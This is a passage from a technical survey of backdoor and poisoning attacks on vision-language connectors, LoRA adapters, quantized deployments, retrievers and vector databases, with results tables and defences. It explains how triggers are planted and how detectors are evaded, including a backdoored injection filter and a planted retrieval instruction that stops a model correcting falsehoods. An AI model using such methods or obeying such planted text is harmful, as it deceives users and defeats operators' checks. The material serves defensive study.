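ChatBridge's query-based connector has separate query vectors for each kind of input, which probably explains why crossing from one kind to another was harder, even with 12,000 optimization steps instead of 500. The text results have little practical meaning because the researchers changed ImageBind's embedding of a sentence rather than the words themselves, so nobody could type the result. For sound, they altered features computed from a recording, so an attacker would still have to produce a recording with those features.

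The backdoor also adds less than these figures suggest. With a clean connector in PandaGPT, directly optimizing the input made the model output the same target sentence for 81.5% of images, 98.5% of sounds and 99.2% of text embeddings. The image backdoor raised the rate by 18 percentage points for images and by less than one point for sounds and text embeddings. Its main advantage is that the attacker can prepare inputs without running the language model or receiving feedback from it. The researchers tested only a harmless fixed sentence, and it is still unknown whether a poisoned connector could redirect instructions or produce a range of harmful answers as reliably.

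On clean inputs, the poisoned connectors never produced the attacker's sentence, and performance fell by at most 1.4%. The cosine similarity between the poisoned and original weights was 0.998 for the image backdoor and more than 0.97 for the sound and text backdoors. These scores make the changes look smaller than they were. Relative to the size of the original weights, the change was 6% for the image backdoor, 24% for sound and 21% for text. A similarity score is also of little use to a defender, because calculating it requires the original file, which the defender could instead compare exactly with the suspect one.

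### Where a connector stores its backdoor

*ProjLens* (2026) examines what changes inside a connector when it acquires a backdoor. The attacker has less control than in the previous study and only adds poisoned examples to a developer's fine-tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned the connector of LLaVA-1.5 on data with one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, leaving the encoder and the language model unchanged.

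| Trigger | Intended behaviour | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | Refuse to answer | 91.8% |
| Colour patch in a fixed place | Add an attacker's sentence to the caption | 98.3% |
| Icon in a random place | Describe a different picture | 97.0% |
| Oil-painting style | Comply with a harmful request | 82.0% |
| Small colour patch | Refuse to answer | 1.5% |
| Noise in a small area | Refuse to answer | 7.7% |

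To explain the two failures, the team trained a small classifier to tell triggered images from clean ones using only the connector's output. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 71% to 98% for the four successful backdoors but 19% and 56% for the two that failed. A connector apparently has to represent the trigger distinctly before the language model can respond to it.

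Some of the successful backdoors were hard to hide. The one for harmful requests reduced the model's score on POPE, a test of whether it reports objects that are not there, from 80.2% to 62.5%. With the refusal backdoor, the model still answered normally on clean images, but its normalized probability for the refusal text rose from 13% to 51%. An auditor might notice this change, but only by measuring probabilities.

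The researchers then looked for the backdoor in the weights. They calculated the change ΔW in each of the connector's two matrices and used singular value decomposition to split it into simple parts:

ΔW x = Σᵢ σᵢ (vᵢ · x) uᵢ

Each part measures how far the input x points in the direction vᵢ and adds a corresponding amount of the direction uᵢ to the output, scaled by the part's strength, σᵢ. Nothing about the overall change looked suspicious. For three of the backdoors, the strongest part accounted for only about 20% of the variation, and no neurons inside the connector became active mainly for triggered images.

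Yet a few parts of the change accounted for most of the refusal backdoor. When the team removed the strongest part of the change to the second matrix, accuracy rose from 6% to 66%, close to the model's 67% on clean images. Adding one part from each matrix to a clean connector did not create a working backdoor, but adding three from each produced refusals on 75% of triggered images.

Fine-tuning had a simpler effect on the visual tokens than on the weights, shifting the tokens of clean and triggered images in nearly the same direction. For the refusal backdoor, the vocabulary items closest to this direction included "I" and "m", which could begin a sentence such as "I'm sorry". The size of each token's shift had a correlation above 0.95 with the length of the encoder's vector for the corresponding image patch.

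*ProjLens* proposes that a trigger changes the lengths of some patch vectors, so the connector moves their tokens by a different amount along the shared direction, which is enough to activate the backdoor. This would explain why refusals also became more likely on clean images. However, the evidence for the role of vector length is mainly correlational, and all of these results come from one model. They may not apply to the connectors made by Wang and colleagues, who deliberately limited changes to the weights during training.

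### What repair costs

Fine-tuning on clean data did little against these attacks. Liu and Zhang fine-tuned their backdoored CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean images for three passes, and the backdoor still worked on 94% of triggered images. Wang and colleagues tried to repair the image-poisoned connector in PandaGPT by fine-tuning it on clean captioned photographs and by fine-pruning, which removes inactive or suspicious parts of a network. They scored captions with SPICE, which measures whether a caption mentions the right objects, attributes and relations.

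| Repair | Caption score | ASR, image | ASR, sound | ASR, text embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.185 | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Fine-tuning, 20 passes | 0.188 | 81.0% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Pruning 30% | 0.171 | 96.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Pruning 40% | 0.165 | 4.0% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

Pruning 40% of the connector removed most of the backdoor and lowered the caption score by about 11%. Some developers might accept that loss, but they would struggle to know how much to prune. Pruning 30% lowered the score by 8% and removed almost none of the backdoor, and developers without the trigger could not measure how much of it remained.

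Processing the input images takes less computation but is easy to circumvent. JPEG compression reduced the image attack's success rate to zero at every quality level tested. When the attacker included an approximation of JPEG in the optimization, the rate rose back to between 82.5% and 93%. Strong enough blurring also stopped the original images, but images optimized to withstand blurring succeeded at least 97% of the time.

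The low-rank removal in *ProjLens* is more precise, but it requires the connector's original weights because it works on the difference between the old and new versions. Someone who downloads a new connector from a stranger does not have those weights. The method suits a developer who has fine-tuned a trusted connector on data that later looks suspect and wants to keep some of what the connector learned. It also worked unevenly. For the backdoor that added a sentence, removing up to five parts from either matrix raised the caption score from 0.37 to 0.42 at best, compared with 0.92 on clean images.

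Replacing a connector of LLaVA's type may be more sensible than repairing it, since many companies can pretrain a new one in a few hours. The new connector will be clean only if its training data are clean, as the poisoned examples in *ProjLens* show. Replacing an encoder is much harder, because training one requires far more data and computation.

### Text backdoors that images can activate

A clean encoder and a clean connector do not protect a system whose language model already contains a backdoor. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, describe an attack called backdoor infection, in which an image activates a backdoor that someone planted using only text. Suppose that a particular word in the prompt makes the model refuse to answer. The word reaches the main layers as a vector, τ, from the token embedding table. An image could have the same effect if one of its visual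 tokens came close enough to that vector:

C(E(x + δ))ᵢ ≈ τ

The index i is any position among the visual tokens. The researchers hypothesize that a trigger vector works at any position in models that place visual tokens and text in one sequence. This step requires no change to the model, so a scan of the vision encoder would find nothing.

The attacker must know the model's weights, the original trigger and the trigger's effect. An attacker who knows all this could often just type the trigger, so infection matters when the attacker can supply a picture but not the text, or when the operator removes known trigger words from prompts.

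Wang, Yang and colleagues planted text backdoors in 13 open vision-language models, using 16 combinations of trigger and behaviour, and also tested a Llama 3.2 model with cross-attention. In the main experiment, they gave the models plain images and placed the trigger in 10% of the visual token positions, apparently by inserting its vector directly instead of altering the pixels. The table shows how often the models refused when given a black image, for one of the four trigger types.

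| Model | No trigger | Trigger in the text | Trigger among the visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 2% | 100% | 97.5% |
| InternVL3 14B | 16% | 100% | 93.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 13B | 16% | 98% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 2.5% | 99.5% | 23.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 7B | 3.5% | 99.5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 10% | 98% | 9.5% |

The results varied as much between triggers as between models. In Qwen2-VL 7B, one trigger raised the refusal rate by 64 percentage points, while two others lowered it by 16 and 17. The study's headline improvement of up to 330% is a relative figure for the best case on Gemma 3 4B.

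Some of the models were also unstable, because the fine-tuning that planted the backdoors used no images. For one trigger type, Qwen2.5-VL 3B showed one of the planted behaviours, responding with negative sentiment, in 3.5% of cases with neither a trigger nor an image, but in 78% when the researchers added only a plain black image. Part of what looks like infection in such a model may therefore be a general tendency to misbehave when given any image.

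Producing a real picture with the required embeddings is a harder test. The team tried this on eight backdoored models, using 100 photographs and up to 500 optimization steps for each. It found working pictures for five models, with success rates of 100%, 83%, 48%, 4% and 4%. Optimizing through the entire model to produce the behaviour directly, without the known trigger, worked on only three. Infection also took less computation for most models because it needs gradients only from the encoder and the connector. On LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 13B, where both methods always succeeded, it needed about a twentieth of the computation per step.

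Llama 3.2 resisted infection in all 16 combinations, and inserting the trigger never raised the rate of the attacker's behaviour by more than two percentage points. Cross-attention may explain this result because it keeps image vectors out of the text sequence, but one model is not enough to separate its effect from other differences in how developers built and trained the model. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest cross-attention as a possible defence, but warn that it may reduce performance and that attackers could target the cross-attention layers directly.

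## Backdoored low-rank adapters

The attack in *Under the Skin* starts from a language model that already contains a text backdoor. The backdoor can come from a low-rank adapter, a small file of weight changes that gives a base model a new skill. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRATK* that complete models from unknown publishers rarely find many users. Adapters are different, because people routinely download them from strangers, and public hubs host hundreds of thousands of them.

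### How an adapter changes a model

An adapter replaces a weight matrix W with W′ = W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, A and B together contain 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. A whole adapter for Llama-2-7B can be about 10 megabytes, while the model is 14 gigabytes.

Given a vector x, the adapted layer computes Wx + B(Ax). The matrix A reduces x to 16 numbers, and B expands these into a correction of 4,096 numbers. A low-rank adapter alters the vectors at every layer it is applied to, whereas a soft prompt or an image prompt adapter passes vectors of its own. Confirming that the base model is the official release therefore verifies W but not BA. For the same reason, the base model's record of refusing harmful requests is weak evidence of how the combination will behave.

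### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters that turn small Qwen 2.5 models into filters that label each prompt as harmless or a prompt injection. The training set had 546 clean examples, to which Lelle added a few injections that began with a trigger phrase and were labeled "harmless". The phrase cited a section of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. An attacker who knows the phrase can get any injection past the filter.

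The table shows how often the trigger worked. Most figures for 15 or fewer examples on the larger model, and for 15 or 20 examples on the smaller one, are averages of three runs. The rest come from single runs.

| Poisoned examples | Model with 1.5 billion weights | Model with 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

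Twenty-five examples are about 4% of the training data. The smaller model's accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95% throughout, so a standard test would not reveal the backdoor. The larger model needed fewer poisoned examples.

The backdoor responded to more than the exact phrase. With 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs triggered it 96% of the time, or 90% when they had no section number. Citations of other technical standards in the same format triggered it only 17% of the time. The model had apparently learned to react to the token "RFC" and a number, not to technical citations in general. A Llama model trained on the same phrase instead reacted to its first word, "per", and let through 90% of injections that began with it. Lelle also tried a made-up authorization phrase, which worked 79% of the time after 25 examples and did not generalize to other kinds of phrase.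 A defender therefore can't predict which part of an unknown trigger a model will have learned.

An attacker doesn't have to train a new backdoor for every task. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to add a backdoor to an existing task adapter without further training. Chen, Sun and colleagues merged backdoors into six published adapters without access to the adapters' original training data (*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, 2025). *When LoRA Betrays* reports a 99.8% success rate for a backdoored image-generator adapter, which produces a picture chosen by the attacker when the prompt contains a trigger word.

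### Adapters that misbehave only after quantization

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A simple version rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step size s:

Q(w) = s · round(w/s)

With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, an error of −0.034. If the operator quantizes the base model but not the adapter, a layer computes

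Q(W)x + BAx = (W + BA)x + (Q(W) − W)x.

The last term is the rounding error. Anyone who applies the same method to the same public model gets the same error, so an attacker can calculate it in advance.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, trained adapters to use quantization error as a trigger, so the prompt needs no secret phrase. When the base model was at full precision, training rewarded correct answers. When it was quantized, training rewarded the attacker's answer for one class of inputs and correct answers for everything else. In one test, a content moderation adapter began to label requests about a restricted subject as safe, no matter who sent them.

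The researchers trained each adapter against five 4-bit quantization methods. The table gives the share of targeted inputs that received the attacker's answer.

| Task and change | Attacked adapter, full precision | Attacked adapter, five 4-bit methods | Original adapter, same methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation: unsafe to safe | 7.3% | 47.7–94.0% | 6.7–10.0% |
| Financial news: negative to neutral | 1.3% | 94.3–100% | 0–4.3% |
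| Tool use: one function to another | 0% | 88.0–97.6% | 0% |

The 7.3% for moderation is ordinary error, since the original adapter made the same mistake equally often. An audit at full precision would therefore find nothing wrong with any of the three.

The attacker does not need to know exactly how the operator will quantize the model. In six tests with 4-bit software not used in training, the attack succeeded on 40–78% of targeted inputs. With an 8-bit method it succeeded on only 12–16%, presumably because finer rounding leaves smaller errors. Merging the adapter into the base model before quantizing reduced the average success rate to 43–63%, but the rate ranged from 2% to 98% depending on the method and task, so merging is not a dependable defence.

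### Classifying adapters from their weights

A hub with hundreds of thousands of adapters would ideally screen them without running them. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated 20 statistics from an adapter's changes to the attention matrices in one layer. These measure how large each change is and how much a few directions dominate it. The researchers reasoned that a backdoor encodes a simple rule, so it should produce a more concentrated change than an ordinary skill. For each of three model families, they trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 of each. None of the three classifiers made a mistake. However, the poisoned adapters used the same two types of trigger in training and testing, and none were designed to evade detection.

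Backdoor detectors do worse on attacks they were not trained on. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on several attacks and tested them on one left out, using PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters that came with an earlier detector, *PEFTGuard* (2024). Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored adapter higher than a clean one; guessing gives 0.5. The paper's own detector, which examines each attention head separately, averaged 0.94. PEFTGuard averaged 0.84 within a 24-hour training limit, and a simpler five-statistic detector from Puertolas Merenciano's group averaged 0.47.

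Z-PEFT also failed in one case, when its training data left out AdaLoRA, a variant that gives different layers different ranks. Its AUROC on AdaLoRA adapters was 0.26, so it usually rated clean adapters as more suspicious than poisoned ones. Lelle similarly found that a different weight statistic separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on the 1.5-billion-weight model but scored only 0.65 on the 7-billion-weight one.

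Puertolas Merenciano's and Pitzalis's detectors read only the changes to attention matrices, but other evidence indicates that backdoors are mainly in the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. When Liu and colleagues removed the feed-forward part of a backdoored mathematics adapter, the share of relevant answers containing a planted brand name dropped from 92.5% to 35%, and the adapter's mathematics score did not fall. An attacker who confined the backdoor to those layers might evade these detectors.

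Pitzalis and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains against the detector. *PEFTGuard* reports that its method withstands several attacks of this kind. The quantization attack barely changed the statistics that Li and colleagues measured, even though it was not designed to evade weight classifiers. For example, the overall size of the moderation adapter's update went from 14.82 to 14.85.

### Testing what the adapted model does

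A behavioural check runs the adapter and looks for unusual responses. Lelle placed 21 phrases, one at a time, in front of known injections and recorded how often each phrase got them past the filter. A phrase that works much better than the average suggests a backdoor. The best phrase exceeded the average by about 0.02 for a clean adapter and 0.70 for one trained on 25 poisoned examples.

On 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters, this check made no errors as long as the test phrases included any RFC citation, even without the exact trigger. With no RFC citations, it caught 25 of the 30 without a false alarm, and the five it missed had weak backdoors trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples. The same threshold worked on the larger model. But the check failed entirely for the made-up authorization phrase when the test phrases included nothing similar. Four clean adapters are too few to estimate the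 false alarm rate. The attacker in these tests controls the training data but does not try to defeat the check.

A defender can instead watch for the trigger while the model is in use. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, monitor the small vector Ax inside the adapter. At each monitored point, they calculate

score = M · log(1 + M/m),

where M is the greatest length of Ax for any token in the prompt and m is the average over all its tokens. If M is 10, the score is 24 when m is 1 but only 11 when m is 5, so the formula picks out prompts in which one or two tokens cause a spike. LoRAScan uses 40 ordinary prompts to find the 5% of points where the score normally varies least, and rejects a prompt if its average score there is unusually high.

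On 75 backdoored adapters from the BackdoorLLM benchmark, the method rejected 98.5% of prompts with a trigger and let through 96.6% of those without one. An operator would lose about 34 of every 1,000 legitimate requests, which may be acceptable for a suspicious adapter but is a significant loss if the method is applied to every adapter on a busy service. The defender needs access to the model's internal vectors but doesn't need to know the trigger. The tests assumed that the attacker was unaware of the method, and Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about it could train an adapter to produce smaller spikes. An attack without a trigger phrase, such as the one that relies on quantization, may produce no spike at all.

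### Comparing refusal directions

Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, look for a backdoor's side effects on refusals. They give a model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and subtract the average internal vectors:

r = mean h(harmful) − mean h(harmless)

Here h is the vector at a given layer, and r is called the refusal direction because it is closely linked to whether the model refuses. The researchers then calculate the cosine similarity between the base model's r and the adapted model's. On Llama-3.1-8B, one clean adapter moved r moderately, while five backdoored adapters moved it much further. This is suggestive, but one clean adapter is too few to show how far harmless adapters usually move r, and the researchers do not propose a threshold for rejecting an adapter.

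LoRA-Patch instead uses the comparison to repair the model. It adds a vector, based mainly on the base model's refusal direction, to the internal vectors of the last eight layers. It was tested on three models with five types of backdoor that make a model comply with harmful requests. The average attack success rate fell from 77% to 39% on Llama-3, from 74% to 40% on Llama-3.1 and from 78% to 50% on Mistral, while mathematics accuracy dropped by about two points or less. In these tests, the defender had a trusted base model but did not know the trigger, and the attacker did not adapt to the defence.

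The attack still works 40 or 50% of the time, so the problem is far from solved. The patch may also work by making the model more likely to refuse, which would leave the backdoor in place. There is no obvious reason why a backdoor that mislabels financial news or inserts an advertisement would disturb the refusal direction.

### Testing the combination that will run

All of these checks can miss a backdoor if the tested system differs from the one in use. A developer should therefore test the adapter with the exact base model, quantization method and other adapters it will run with, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

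Li and colleagues propose a paired audit for quantized models. The defender runs the adapter on the same labelled inputs with the full-precision base model and with the quantized one, then counts the answers that were acceptable before quantization and wrong after it. The adapter fails if the share of such answers in any group of inputs exceeds a set limit. With 60 inputs per group, the audit rejected the attacked adapters in 99 to 100% of trials and the original adapters in at most 4%. The trials reused the same few adapters with different inputs, so they do not show how the audit would perform on a wide range of attacks. The audit would also miss an ordinary backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, because the labelled inputs would not contain the phrase.

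Some attacks require two adapters. *LoRango* (2026) describes pairs of adapters for image generators that each behave normally alone but produce an unrequested result when a user loads both, so testing each file separately would not reveal the attack. Even without an attacker, a combination of adapters may not be what its label suggests. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) excluded two public adapters from an experiment because one contained an empty update and the other was made for a different base model.

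A repaired adapter needs another test after any further training. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), removing a few directions from an adapter's weights cut a backdoor's success rate to zero in about five seconds, but one pass of retraining restored it to 100%. Repairing the adapter with training on 100 to 1,000 clean examples lasted longer. The backdoor stayed inactive after one such pass of retraining, but its success rate rose to between 42% and 67% after a second.

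## Attacks on the vectors between retriever and generator

Backdoored adapters change how a language model processes its input, but an attacker can also influence which documents it receives without modifying the language model. Retrieval systems choose documents by comparing vectors, so the attacker can either plant a document whose vector is close to those of many questions or tamper with the model that computes the vectors.

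### How dense retrieval ranks documents

A retriever selects the passages whose vectors lie closest to the question's. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe two further steps: the system first cuts its documents into chunks, and a second model may re-rank the most similar ones before their text goes into the prompt. The score of a document d for a question x is

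s(x, d) = sim(f(x), g(d)),

where f and g are the encoders for questions and documents, and sim is usually the cosine or the dot product.

Suppose a company's help desk uses vectors of three numbers. A question about passwords has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) and one about refunds has (0.8, 0, 0.6). The genuine help pages on these subjects have the vectors (0.28, 0.96, 0) and (0.28, 0, 0.96). All four vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product. The password question and the password page have a similarity of 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.80. An attacker plants a document at the average of the two questions, (0.8, 0.3, 0.3).

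| Question | Password page | Refund page | Planted document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Refund | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The planted document ranks first for both questions, although it doesn't have to be about either subject. Its largest gain comes from the first number, which represents what the questions have in common and is much smaller for the legitimate pages.

### Documents that reach the generator as vectors

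In an ordinary system, the vectors only determine which text the generator receives. A filter can still check that text, although the reason it ranked so highly may not be clear from the text itself.

This check is not possible for the compressed documents that xRAG and REFRAG (Lin et al.) pass to the generator as vectors. In xRAG, a document's search vector determines its rank and also supplies all the information the generator receives about the document.

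Researchers do not appear to have published an attack on xRAG or REFRAG as of December 2026. The closest work may be CompressionAttack, which *Out of Sight* (2026) cites as an attack on prompt compression in agents. Experiments with soft prompts suggest a real risk, since a single vector can make a model recite a long text. But an attacker who planted a vector in xRAG's database would not control the connector that converts it for the generator, and the vector would have to both rank highly and produce the desired output. A vector close to many questions might rank highly but give the generator little usable information after conversion.

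### Hubness and adversarial hubs

Hubness is the tendency of some points in high-dimensional spaces to be near neighbours of very many other points. It occurs without an attacker and makes search systems return the same few items for unrelated queries.

In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain why the centre of a collection is a favourable position. Suppose that document vectors scatter randomly around a centre, and let m be the sum of the variances of their coordinates. The average squared distance is about m from a document to the centre and 2m between two documents, because both documents deviate from the centre. Typical documents are therefore about √2 times as far from each other as from a vector at the centre.

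In two or three dimensions this hardly matters, because distances vary so much that most documents have a neighbour much closer than the centre. In hundreds of dimensions, the random differences average out and nearly all squared distances between documents are close to 2m. The researchers prove that, for normally distributed vectors, the centre is then very likely to be closer to a given document than any other document is. This requires, roughly, that the number of dimensions with substantial variance is large compared with log n and that no single direction dominates. In simulations, the centre was almost never the nearest neighbour in 10 dimensions but could be nearest to every vector in 1,000 dimensions. Real collections have almost no vectors near their centre to compete with one planted there.

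In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) turned ordinary pictures and sounds into hubs. They averaged the embeddings of 100 random captions, then altered a picture, within a perturbation budget of 16, to move its embedding towards the average. They added the picture to a collection of 5,000 photographs and searched the collection with 25,000 captions. With the encoder ImageBind, the altered picture was the top result for about 21,000 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub. The correct photograph came first for 11% of captions, down from 48%, but still appeared in the top ten for about 80%.

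This happened because the altered pictures reached a cosine similarity of 0.39 with captions in general, while photographs averaged only 0.31 with their own captions. The attack worked less well when the queries were also images, because images are already fairly similar to one another in this space. In a test with 200 bird photographs, a hub ranked first for only 5.5% of image queries, although it reached the top ten for 88%.

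A hub can also target one subject. Zhang and colleagues grouped the captions into 1,000 clusters and made hubs for individual clusters. These hubs ranked first for every caption in their own cluster and for 8.6% of the others. Such a hub is harder to notice than one that appears in results for every subject.

An attacker without access to the encoder needs a similar one. Hubs computed on three other models ranked first for about 77% of captions on ImageBind, whose image encoder is closely related to one of the three. On models with a ResNet encoder, they ranked first for at most 0.2%. In an image search application from the database company Pinecone, which uses its own variant of CLIP, a hub reached the top five results for 32% of queries. A randomly chosen picture would have done so for about 2.5%.

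### Hubs in text databases

Text cannot change in tiny steps as pixels can, so text made to act as a hub usually has odd wording. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) searched for 32-token strings that would act as hubs. The strings' embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 with the ideal hub vectors, but the strings did not read as normal sentences.

An attacker who can write vectors into the database avoids this difficulty by attaching any text to any vector. Such an attack is plausible because people share document collections with precomputed embeddings on public sites, and developers may load them without recomputing the embeddings. In their Black-Hole Attack, Li and colleagues divided each collection into more than 3,000 clusters and planted vectors near the centre of each, because vectors near a single centre are retrieved for too few questions when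 a collection covers many subjects. The planted vectors made up 1% of the database, which would be 10,000 entries in a database of a million.

When the attacker had a copy of the whole database, planted vectors filled 68 to 77% of the top-ten places on HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, and 30 to 55% on MS MARCO, a web-search collection. On three public datasets with precomputed embeddings, at least one planted vector reached the top ten for 94 to 99% of queries. In a complete question-answering system, the attack lowered F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on a harder set.

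The attacker doesn't always need the database. In another version of the attack, the researchers computed cluster centres from public questions, using the same embedding model. This version filled more than 30% of the top-ten places on 10 of 14 collections, and on six it worked better than the version that used the documents. Questions tend to occupy a different region from documents, so centres computed from questions are better placed to intercept new ones. The attack did poorly on the four collections where questions and documents had very similar embeddings.

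Recomputing every embedding from its text removes vectors planted this way. Li and colleagues consider this too resource-intensive to do often, but a spot check could reveal the attack. If 1% of the vectors don't match their text, a random sample of 500 has a 99% chance of containing at least one of them. The check requires the original embedding model, and it would not detect a hub made from real text, because the hub's vector would match that text.

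### DisarmRAG

A poisoned retriever can return an attacker's document even if the document's text doesn't resemble the question. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses this to overcome a weakness of earlier attacks, which planted false statements as ordinary text. Those attacks succeeded 82% of the time on average under favourable conditions, but only 22% when the system prompt told the language model to check the retrieved material and use its own knowledge.

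DisarmRAG therefore also plants an instruction that discourages the model from correcting false information. Such an instruction has little in common with a question about history, for example, so an unmodified retriever would not select it. The attacker alters the retriever to return the instruction, along with the false statements, for chosen questions. To find instructions that work against unfamiliar system prompts, the researchers alternated between improving the instruction and strengthening the prompt that defends against it.

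Ordinary fine-tuning could make the retriever return the instruction, but it would also shift the embeddings of unrelated questions. Dai and colleagues instead trained an editor, a small network that converts the gradient for one example into a restricted change to a weight matrix:

ΔW = UVᵀ

U and V are thin matrices, as in a low-rank adapter, which limits how the edit can change the retriever. The editor's training rewarded success on the chosen questions and penalized changes on unrelated inputs. The edited retriever's performance on BEIR, a standard collection of search tests, differed from the original's by less than 1%.

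The retriever returned the planted instruction for every targeted question. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GPT-4o mini then gave the attacker's answer 94% of the time, a rate 46 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier attack. The rate was similar for two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 (95%) and QwQ (93%). These models judged the evidence after the retriever had selected both the false statements and the instruction to trust them.

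The attack is hard to carry out because the victim must install the altered retriever and index the attacker's texts. The instruction also reaches the generator as readable text, so a filter that looks for instructions in retrieved documents might catch it.

### Malicious retrievers in agents that search repeatedly

*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) shows what a malicious retriever can do when the attacker cannot add documents. The paper studies agents that search several times, using the results of one search to choose the next query. The victim downloads the retriever but uses its own trusted documents and an uncompromised agent.

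The attacker chooses a trigger, such as the word "author", but cannot predict the queries the agent will write. In the system tested, each search combines the user's original question with the agent's new query, so a trigger in the question is present in every search.

Retrievers normally learn by scoring the correct document above other candidates. The attack uses the same kind of training with a wrong document in the correct one's place. To keep a particular document d* in the results, it minimizes

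L = L_clean − λ Σₜ log [exp(s(xₜ, d*)/τ) / Σ_d exp(s(xₜ, d)/τ)].

Here xₜ is the triggered input in round t, the inner sum covers the candidate documents, τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between scores, and λ sets the strength of the attack. L_clean is the ordinary loss on questions without the trigger, and it preserves normal retrieval. In the main experiments, about 91% of the training examples were clean. In attacks meant to hide useful evidence, the backdoor changed F1 on questions without the trigger by less than two points.

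Xu and colleagues tested three aims on two retrievers, two sets of questions, or both. The table compares questions with and without the trigger on the same backdoored retriever.

| Attacker's aim | Effect on the search | Fall in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hide useful evidence | Irrelevant passages displace supporting ones | 19–31 |
| Keep returning one document | The document is in the top three in every round for at least 99.8% of questions | 22–30 |
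| Prolong the search | 78–88% more rounds and 80–126% more time at the highest strength | 24–29 |

The document in the second row was an unrelated page about Pavia Cathedral. Without the trigger, it appeared for only 2 to 3% of questions. The test shows control over retrieval but not over the answer, since an attacker who wanted a particular false answer would need a suitable document already in the collection. The agents also searched for about one extra round, which returned the same page.

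Ordinary users can set off a trigger as common as the word "author". On 90 unaltered questions that contained it, F1 was 14 to 35 points lower than with the original retriever. A common trigger therefore does more damage, but it also makes the attack easier to discover, because an evaluator who compared the two retrievers on such questions would notice the difference.

Fine-tuning on clean data did not remove the backdoor. After five passes, F1 on triggered HotpotQA questions was 25.5, almost the same as before. The researchers also found that an incomplete clean-up can make a backdoor harder to detect while leaving it active.

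### Inspecting document embeddings and rankings

A defender can look for hubs by running many test questions and counting how often each document appears in the results. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner from Cisco that does this. The scanner also checks whether a document appears for unrelated groups of questions and whether it still appears after small changes to the question vectors. On their benchmarks, it found 90% of the planted hubs when it flagged 0.2% of all items, and all of them at 0.4%. Flagging 0.2% of a database of a million documents leaves 2,000 items to review, and a hub can do harm until the next scan.

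Pathak and Sharma test each document before it enters the database. Their score is

h(d) = (1/M) × (number of test questions j for which d · qⱼ > τⱼ),

where M is the number of test questions, qⱼ is the vector of question j, and τⱼ is the score of the document now in tenth place for that question. The score is therefore the share of test questions for which the new document would enter the top ten. With 5,571 test vectors, most of them real questions, the limit was about four. The check added 3% to the time needed to add a document.

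At this limit, the gate caught all the hubs in the main test that were made by choosing vectors directly, and it held back about 1% of ordinary documents. It caught an average of 91% of hubs made from real tokens. But it also held back 86% of natural hubs, the 1% of documents that appear most often in honest results. The score cannot distinguish these from an attack, so someone has to check where they came from.

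Studies disagree on whether scanning each subject separately helps detect subject-specific hubs. Habler and colleagues report that it found every targeted hub that a general scan had missed. Pathak and Sharma found no benefit, because in their collections a document that ranked highly throughout one subject also ranked highly outside it. They expect separate scans to help when a subject is isolated from the rest. With one of five encoders, their general gate caught only 58% of subject-specific hubs.

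A detector's effectiveness also depends on its test queries. Li and colleagues tried a detector that uses stored documents as queries. It reduced the attacker's share of the top ten results on HotpotQA from 77% to 7% when the attacker's vectors were planted at the centres of document clusters. The share fell only from 93% to 92% when the vectors were planted at the centres of question clusters, because few documents were close enough to those vectors to retrieve them.

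Querybank normalization is another option, which corrects the rankings without removing anything by lowering the scores of items that rank first for many typical queries. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it stopped general hubs from ranking first at all, but hubs aimed at one cluster of captions still ranked first for 95% of those captions. The normalization also has to be recalculated whenever the collection changes, or it misses new hubs.

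These methods look for suspicious documents, so they could easily miss a backdoored retriever that misbehaves only when a question contains its trigger. For example, a scan probably would not expose the page about Pavia Cathedral unless it included enough questions containing the trigger "author".

### Good ranking scores and unusable thresholds

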